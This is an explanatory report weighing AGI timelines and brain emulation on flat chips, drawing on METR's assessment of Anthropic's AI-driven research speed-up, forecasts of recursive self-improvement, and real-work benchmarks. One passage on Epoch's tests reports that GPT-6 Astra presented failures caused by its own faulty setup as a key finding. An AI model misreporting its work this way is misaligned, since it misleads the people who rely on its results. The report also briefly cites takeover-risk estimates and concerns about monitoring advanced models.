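# Is Artificial General Intelligence More Than a Year Away, and Can Flat Silicon Chips Emulate the Brain?

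## What do the two claims say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, at least as well as they do. Estimates of when it will arrive range from "it already has" to well into the 2030s. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how fast AI is improving, and partly because they define AGI differently.

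Sceptics in this dispute make two claims. The timing claim is that AGI will not exist before about December 2027. The hardware claim is that silicon circuits cannot emulate a brain, because the circuits are flat and the brain's wiring is three-dimensional.

Neither claim implies the other. If AGI takes until 2033, and in 2050 engineers get a faithful copy of a human brain running on ordinary flat chips, then the timing claim is right and the hardware claim is wrong. The reverse is true if flat chips never emulate a brain, but by next summer a language model that copies no brain can do whatever intellectual work a person can.

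The timing claim follows from the hardware claim only if AGI requires a brain emulation, in which case no emulation by December 2027 would mean no AGI by then. Otherwise, the hardware claim could be correct and have no bearing on the date. *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint that sets out the hardware claim in detail, does not assert that AGI requires a brain emulation, and allows that current AI systems may not need brain-like hardware.

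### Which AGI?

Nobody can judge the timing claim without a definition of AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sorted the published definitions by two questions. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is whether the tasks include anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. They found no consensus in industry or academia. They would drop the term, partly because they think humans are not very general either. They point out that even Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess by the standard of computers. Their two questions are useful even if we keep the term.

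AGI, in the sense closest to ordinary usage, means AI that matches people at intellectual tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper splits cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. It deliberately leaves out physical skills. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the 57% is a poor guide to where AI stands now.

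Other definitions measure AI against paid work. OpenAI's charter, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is looser than the well-educated adult standard in one way, since a system could fail at every unpaid task and still qualify. It is also much harder to meet, because the system has to outperform the people who do each job for a living, and the wording doesn't exempt plumbing or nursing. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could assess it, because the list of jobs to test keeps growing. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a cruder measure that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used, $100 billion in profit, and reject it because the iPhone made billions without being intelligent.

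An even stricter definition of AGI is a system that beats the best experts at virtually everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls this top-expert-dominating AI. It also forecasts an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, but gave only a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. So if AGI means beating top experts, even this group, whose timelines are very short, thinks the timing claim has roughly even odds of being true.

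Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it includes physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would both read Shakespeare and grease a car. The "coffee test", usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. If AGI must do physical work, it requires solving the problems of robotics as well as those of software, and there is no reason to expect both to be solved in the same year.

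On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the expected date of AGI differs by about three years between two definitions. In mid-2026, users' central forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. For the first "general" AI, it was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The weak forecast falls before December 2027, so under that definition these users thought the timing claim more likely wrong than right. Under the strong definition, the entire range falls after December 2027. Both questions also require a public announcement, so a system that a company kept secret would not count.

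Some forecasts concern events other than an AI system reaching a given capability. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six possible endpoints for a "timeline", including the first system with a given capability, the first effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. The timing claim concerns the first system with a given capability. AGI could exist for some time before it had much effect on the economy.

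### One system, several verdicts

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much the answer depends on the definition of AGI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

People argued over evidence from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

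In August 2025, the research firm Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. The lowest of its stages, "competent" AGI, only has to work within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester judged in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra met this standard. Astra wrote its own software libraries in the middle of a game and learned from its mistakes, though only within a single session.

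ARC Prize, which runs the test, disagreed. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world mostly lacks, so a near-perfect score on them was a milestone but not proof of AGI. ARC Prize had said the same when it launched the test, before any model came close to such a score.

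Astra would fail to meet other definitions for other reasons. Forrester noted that it lost what it had learned in a session when the session ended. A system with that defect cannot reach 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, where storing new memories is a tenth of the score. Astra would also fail the coffee test because it has no hands. These verdicts are compatible because they rest on different definitions of AGI, so someone who says "AGI is here" and someone who says "AGI is years off" may agree about everything Astra can do.

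### Neurons and chips

The hardware claim compares two kinds of machinery, and a reader needs a little of each.

A neuron is a cell that collects input from other neurons. When the combined input crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre, the axon. The axon branches many times, and its branches form synapses, the connections through which the spike makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and changes in their strength are a large part of how a brain learns. A neuron's fan-out is the number of other neurons it sends its signal to.

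A transistor is a tiny switch that an electrical signal turns on or off. A chip is a thin piece of silicon that can hold many billions of transistors, joined by metal wiring into circuits that store data and do arithmetic. In an ordinary, or planar, circuit, the transistors all lie in one flat layer, with several layers of wiring above or below. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video game graphics, but they also suit AI because both tasks require doing the same simple calculations an enormous number of times at once.

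A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory and has to fetch it before using it, in steps timed by a clock. A brain has no such clock, and each neuron fires when it receives enough input. Synapse strengths, which store much of the brain's memory, are located where the signals pass. When a neuron fires, its branches carry the signal to thousands of others at roughly the same time, while a GPU has to process the corresponding updates in batches.

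*The Dimensionality Gap* collects five figures for the human brain from the neuroscience literature, and most of the arithmetic about emulation rests on them.

| Quantity | Approximate figure |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) |
| Fan-out | 7,000 per neuron |
| Average firing rate | 1 spike per second per neuron |
| Power | 20 watts |

These round numbers don't quite agree. Multiplying 86 billion neurons by a fan-out of 7,000 gives about 6 × 10¹⁴ connections, six times the figure for synapses, so 10¹⁴ is best read as an order of magnitude. The firing rate is less certain. The preprint uses 1 spike per second to calculate how much memory traffic an emulation needs, about 10 to calculate communication between parts of a chip, and 0.1 as a low estimate. Numbers this rough give little support to a conclusion that would change if they were off by a factor of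 ten in either direction. The 20 watts is a common assumption. ARC Prize also uses it, and estimates that the electricity for a person's brain during a 90-minute test session would cost about 0.6 cents.

### What would count as emulating a brain?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's structure and activity closely enough to behave as that brain would. A brain simulation is a computer model of neurons and their connections that need not match any particular brain or reproduce its behaviour. Simulations are much easier to build, and a "brain-scale" model in the news is usually a simulation.

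Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation by how the outputs are produced. An emulation gives the same outputs as the original because it runs the same internal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation, a term they use rather broadly, matches the outputs by any means. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain.

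The hardware claim depends heavily on the chosen level of detail. A modeller can treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, divide it into compartments, or track the chemistry of its membrane, and each finer level multiplies the computing required. Nobody yet knows which details a faithful emulation needs. *The Dimensionality Gap* uses a fairly simple model, treating each neuron as a threshold and each synapse as an adjustable number. If emulation needs more detail than that, the paper's estimates of the resources required are too low.

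### Three meanings of "cannot"

"Flat chips cannot emulate a brain" might mean that no flat machine could do so even in principle, however large or slow. A flat machine that took a year to emulate one second of a brain's activity would refute this claim.

The claim might instead mean that flat chips cannot emulate the brain at a feasible cost. That depends on speed, electricity, the number of chips, and how much someone will pay. The answer can change as hardware gets cheaper or budgets grow, even if the chip's geometry stays the same.

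The claim about chips might instead mean that flat silicon chips cannot emulate the brain within a year. This version is by far the easiest to defend, and it is the only one the timing argument needs, given the premise that AGI requires an emulation.

*The Dimensionality Gap* moves between all three. Its abstract calls the obstacles "architectural incompatibilities" rather than engineering inconveniences, which sounds like a claim of impossibility in principle. Its limitations section calls the same results "lower bounds, not impossibility proofs" and grants that a large enough cluster of GPUs could overcome the obstacles by brute force. The preprint considers this impractical because the cluster would need between 10,000 and a million GPUs and would draw megawatts. That is a strange threshold for impracticality in 2026, since OpenAI had already used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra,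 according to Axios. Elsewhere the preprint extrapolates that memory speed will take 20 to 30 years to catch up and energy efficiency about 40.

Someone can consistently reject the strongest version and accept the weakest. The Allen Institute, which contributed to the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, describes the emulation of a human brain as "a matter of when, not if", and puts it a few decades away. Flat chips need not be the cause of the delay. Zanichelli and colleagues list memory capacity and the links between chips among the limits on models of mammal brains, but they regard the shortage of data as more fundamental. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, let alone recordings of the same brain's activity, and a three-dimensional chip would not provide either.

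## Who says AGI is here or a year away, and on what evidence?

The two most prominent people to declare that AGI is here help run companies that profit from it, and they have offered little evidence. The case that AGI is about a year away is much stronger, and is based mostly on measurements of how fast one company, Anthropic, is improving its Claude models.

### "AGI has arrived"

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the GPUs that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. On 6 September 2026, three days after Astra's release, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and that another 400,000 GPUs were on their way. He gave no definition, as The Next Web noted in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He had already announced AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, according to TechSpot's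 *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Popularity is poor evidence of general ability, because software with a narrow use, such as a spreadsheet, can also be popular.

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, from Fox Business, reports that Huang and Nvidia define AGI as an AI system that passes professional certifications and standardised tests in a range of fields, with top-tier scores. This standard is easy to meet in 2026, because exams are among the things language models do best. GPT-4 was already passing a simulated bar exam in 2023. If AGI means passing exams, it probably arrived before Astra, and its arrival is little evidence that AI can do the jobs the exams are for.

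Nvidia has a large stake in the answer. It put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion of shares in its own customers, The Next Web reported, and it has yet to book the revenue from those 400,000 GPUs. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had just called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Fox Business, and Axios reported that he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. By AGI he apparently meant systems that are generally smarter than humans, a definition that is vaguer than the wording about paid work in OpenAI's charter and comes with no test. At the launch, OpenAI's official account listed benchmark scores and didn't use the word AGI.

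A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, but neither man offered evidence beyond Astra's performance. Outsiders can examine that performance, and ARC Prize did not accept it as proof.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay with a very different tone on the day of Huang's post. He argued that no lab could safely keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer, because none had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring them. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reposted the essay and called it important. The essay isn't evidence against AGI, since someone can think a system falls short of AGI and is still too capable to scale up carelessly.

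### Anthropic's forecast

Unlike most AI companies, Anthropic has committed itself to a date, predicting that "powerful AI" would exist by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes the meaning of that phrase from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the essay, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. That is much closer to the definition of AGI based on top experts than to the one based on a well-educated adult.

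In a post, Redwood, an AI safety organisation, gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it were more precise and explained why it was unlikely to come true. The post predates the evidence of autumn 2026, which has made a date in 2027 look more plausible, though early 2027 is now only weeks away.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was warning that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that he called on the industry to slow down. Asking for a slowdown isn't obviously a way to promote his product, but calling the product dangerously powerful is also a kind of advertising, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

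### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

Most of the recent argument about timing goes back to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

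They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

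That number depends on the method of analysis, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent climb look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

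The figure also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the newer internal models rule this out.

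METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. The 80% is the least certain number in the argument, and Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for it.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the removed evidence is stronger than the public evidence. But METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations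 were very uncertain about what it showed overall.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. None of this suggests that the estimate is dishonest, but it does mean that the rest of us have to trust a small team's judgement. Brinsa notes that most of that team, but not all, concluded there had been a doubling.

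Anthropic's own estimates were not far off, and it and METR disagree mainly about whether the speed-up is above or below 2. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though less than twice as fast. An unpublished version put the central estimate slightly below 2, and Anthropic thought this number was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

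This matters to Anthropic because its safety policy commits it to treating AI progress as "dramatically accelerated" once progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. She works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment and saw only the public version. METR was more cautious in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

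### From a doubling to a date

The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November turns METR's estimate into a forecast. Lifland and colleagues first estimate how much of the acceleration AI causes, and conclude that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be at historical rates. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, and the causes multiply, AI's part is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74. Simple proportion would give 1.8. Applied to METR's wider range, the multiplicative calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.4, so the uncertainty about the doubling matters far more than the choice of method.

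A speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the project's scenario from 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superhuman. This was a surprise, partly because the project had earlier found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later about 75%, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

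The project's own model had also made this result unlikely. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their forecast then gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The project mostly concluded that its model was wrong, rather than METR's measurement. That is reasonable, but it means the new forecast depends heavily on METR's number being about right. The forecasters say that METR's report was the biggest single influence on them.

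They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, adjusted to fit a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much research speed-up each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
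| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement in the table is less impressive than it looks because most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from other figures about work inside AI companies, so an error there would shift several of them together. Davidson's model also assumes that AI can keep speeding itself up through better software alone. The February date is the least convincing. The full model typically reaches it only if, by September 2026, AI was already as good as a median human researcher at "research taste", the skill of picking promising experiments. That fits poorly with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.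 When the model was also given a speed-up of only 1.2 for May, its predictions moved later.

After weighing all this, the team settled on the forecasts already mentioned: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the team's shortest timelines, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The team posted the update quickly and warns that it may contain modelling errors, but doubts that these would change the main conclusions. It also uses the forecast to argue for pausing AI development, so it has a stake in the answer, though a different one from Huang's.

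### How AI could speed up its own development

These forecasts depend on a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, so progress speeds up. Whether progress does speed up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one.

If AI has doubled a company's pace, the next advance that would once have taken a year takes six months. The table shows what happens after that under three invented assumptions.

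| Each year's worth of progress makes the pace | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 6 months | 4 months | 2.7 months | 1.8 months | About 14 months |
| No faster | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 10% slower | 6 months | 6.7 months | 7.4 months | 8.2 months | About 28 months |

In the top row, better AI speeds up research more than the harder remaining problems slow it down. In the bottom row, the harder problems outweigh the speedup, and progress slows again. All three companies look identical in the first six months, when each is running at twice its old pace, so we can't infer from a doubling alone that an explosion is coming.

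If the top row continued forever, the times would add up to 18 months, after which the company would have made unlimited progress. That can't happen, so something, such as a shortage of chips for running experiments, must eventually stop the acceleration. The question is whether it stops before or after AI overtakes the best human researchers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but METR's analysis of the bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

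Cotra argues that a doubling is more significant than it sounds, because AI must be making the researchers themselves far more than twice as fast.

Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. AI speeds up only the improvement of algorithms, so to double overall progress, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving them requires researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. If the number of chips follows its old trend, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

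She then adds to her estimate because ideas get harder to find, and a company that has been moving quickly for months has already used up many of the easy ones. Her result is a speed-up of about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to her figure.

The match gives her argument some support but doesn't prove much. Cotra herself says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and Lifland and colleagues warn that people's reports of their own speed-up may be too optimistic. Her calculation also gives a reason for doubt about future progress. If it takes a tenfold speed-up of every researcher to double progress, doubling it again would take a much larger speed-up, unless Anthropic also got a lot more computing power for experiments.

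### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

This is a startling rise for six months, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any bias in how Claude judges such work would bias the result. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't show how important that work is. Claude could lead a quarter of all projects while people still made most of the decisions that determine how good the next model is, and METR's findings on model training suggest something like this.

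Several people have extrapolated the trend, including Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Todd expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the two figures above reaches 100% a little later, in early 2028. Neither extrapolation allows for the last tasks being the hardest to automate. If they are, the curve will flatten well before 100%.

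### Would faster research give us AGI?

Even if METR is right about everything, it measured the pace of improvement at only one company, on tasks with clear answers. AGI requires much more. A system could design excellent experiments and still be a poor lawyer, or be unable to learn a new job over several months the way an ordinary employee can.

The AI Futures Project replies that this gap won't last long, because once AI can do AI research better than people, a company can put a vast number of AI researchers to work on whatever its models still do badly. That may well be right, but it's a prediction about what those AI researchers will achieve, and nobody has measured it. The project seems to accept this, because it is more confident of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 than of an AI that beats experts at everything.

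The restriction to Anthropic matters less, because only one company needs to build AGI. If Anthropic is moving faster than everyone else, the industry average is not the relevant number. But a single company's record is short and noisy. METR compared one year with the nineteen months before it, and if the earlier period was unusually slow, normal progress would look like acceleration. METR lists this among the ways it could be wrong.

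### What do other forecasters think?

Paul Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel on 16 November 2026 that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). By superintelligence he meant AI much better than people at almost everything. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human ratings. He had recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking as a private citizen.

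That number is high, but it still leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence won't exist by November 2027. Superintelligence is also a higher bar than AGI in the ordinary sense, so his odds for a system that only matches people should be at least as high.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) cites two pieces of evidence that moved him. They were METR's report and a run of hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, before Anthropic announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Unlike METR's evidence, the mathematics is public, so anyone with the training can check it. But it has the same limitation as METR's evidence, because a proof is either right or wrong, and most jobs give much less definite feedback.

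Others who follow the evidence closely are less sure about 2027. Mowshowitz, who thinks people should have expected METR's result, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". Even without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's figure was far from what some well-informed people believed.

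The widest disagreement came in a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave this about a 20% chance, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Patel's view is between theirs. He expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he called it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

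The shortest of these forecasts depend on nobody slowing down, which is far from certain. Pachocki expects slowdowns, Amodei has asked for one, and Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months. If any of these slowdowns happens, AGI by December 2027 is less likely than forecast, even if the forecasters have judged the technology correctly.

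## What evidence suggests that AGI is more than a year away?

Forecasts of AGI in 2027 rest mostly on how fast AI is improving, while arguments for a later date mostly start from what it still does badly. Both observations can be true, because a system can improve very quickly and still have a long way to go. So for each weakness we need to know how serious it is and whether another year of progress is likely to remove it.

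### Can AI do a real job?

Most benchmarks use questions that a computer can grade, and few jobs consist of such questions. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested AI models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the small first trial, in which Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each one unaided. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

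In October 2026, Epoch gave six AI models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders compared the results with a list of what Epoch would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would hand a task over to AI only if the AI met every requirement.

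Models that score 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who used the result without checking it.

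Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of general capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for using AI to check AI's work.

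AI would need these skills to take over AI research. A company still needs human researchers if its models mistake setup errors for discoveries, so the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 can come true only if models stop making such mistakes within months.

It may well change. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Claude Fable gained 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Two Claude models also reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try. If a test drops the tasks AI has mastered, it will keep showing AI failing at the rest, however many tasks AI masters. Epoch's sample is also tiny and comes entirely from one research organisation.

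The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that when the index was released, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, did so on 15.8%, partly because it had better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use files and tools.

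Both sides can use these figures. Fable 5 failed on five out of six projects, but its score was 6.3 times the original one, and another proportional rise would bring it to almost exactly 100%. We shouldn't expect this, since the remaining projects are probably the harder ones, but the calculation does show that a low score is a poor guide to the following year.

AI does even worse on a test of long office projects. AA-Briefcase, built by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks from four projects that each last several weeks, with thousands of files such as emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the top model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

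The 3% is partly due to strict scoring. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 85% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all 20 only about 4% of the time. A manager might find such work useful, but would still have to read all of it and fix an average of three mistakes. The manager therefore couldn't leave the model to do the job alone.

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, chose test tasks from fields where it expects AI to earn the most, including chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12%. They designed the test to track the best models, so it is better for comparing models than for measuring how far AI is from a typical professional.

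Some people who use the models for a living are more impressed. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, gave GPT-6 Astra every practical task its testers could think of and judged it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". OpenAI goes further in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, advertising "a new standard for professional work". Epoch's results suggest that professionals still do better work. Software is also an unusually favourable case for AI, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Even there, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, although the model led the paper's test overall.

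### Can we rely on the answers?

Current models also fail at some tasks that take a person about a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, collects 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

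The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in a group differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they would get all 16 answers right only 86% of the time, on average.

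Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal when a job has many steps. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when the researchers required 16 correct answers. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never notices a mistake, will complete 100 steps without an error only about 13% of the time. Real agents catch some of their mistakes but not all, as Epoch's pilot experiment shows.

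However, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was held back less by inconsistency than by about a dozen questions it consistently got wrong. It was right on 97.8% of single tries. It had a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of being right all four times. These figures are so close that Astra must have been either always right or always wrong on almost every question. Weaker models were more erratic.

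People make mistakes too. Individual human testers, working with pen and paper, answered the original question from each group correctly 90.8% of the time. The researchers didn't ask anyone to answer repeatedly or to try the other three versions, so we don't know how consistent people are. If their mistakes were independent, a person who tried each of the four versions once would get them all right only about 68% of the time. For every question, at least one AI model had also given a wrong answer while the researchers were writing the test. The test therefore exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions, and it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people overall.

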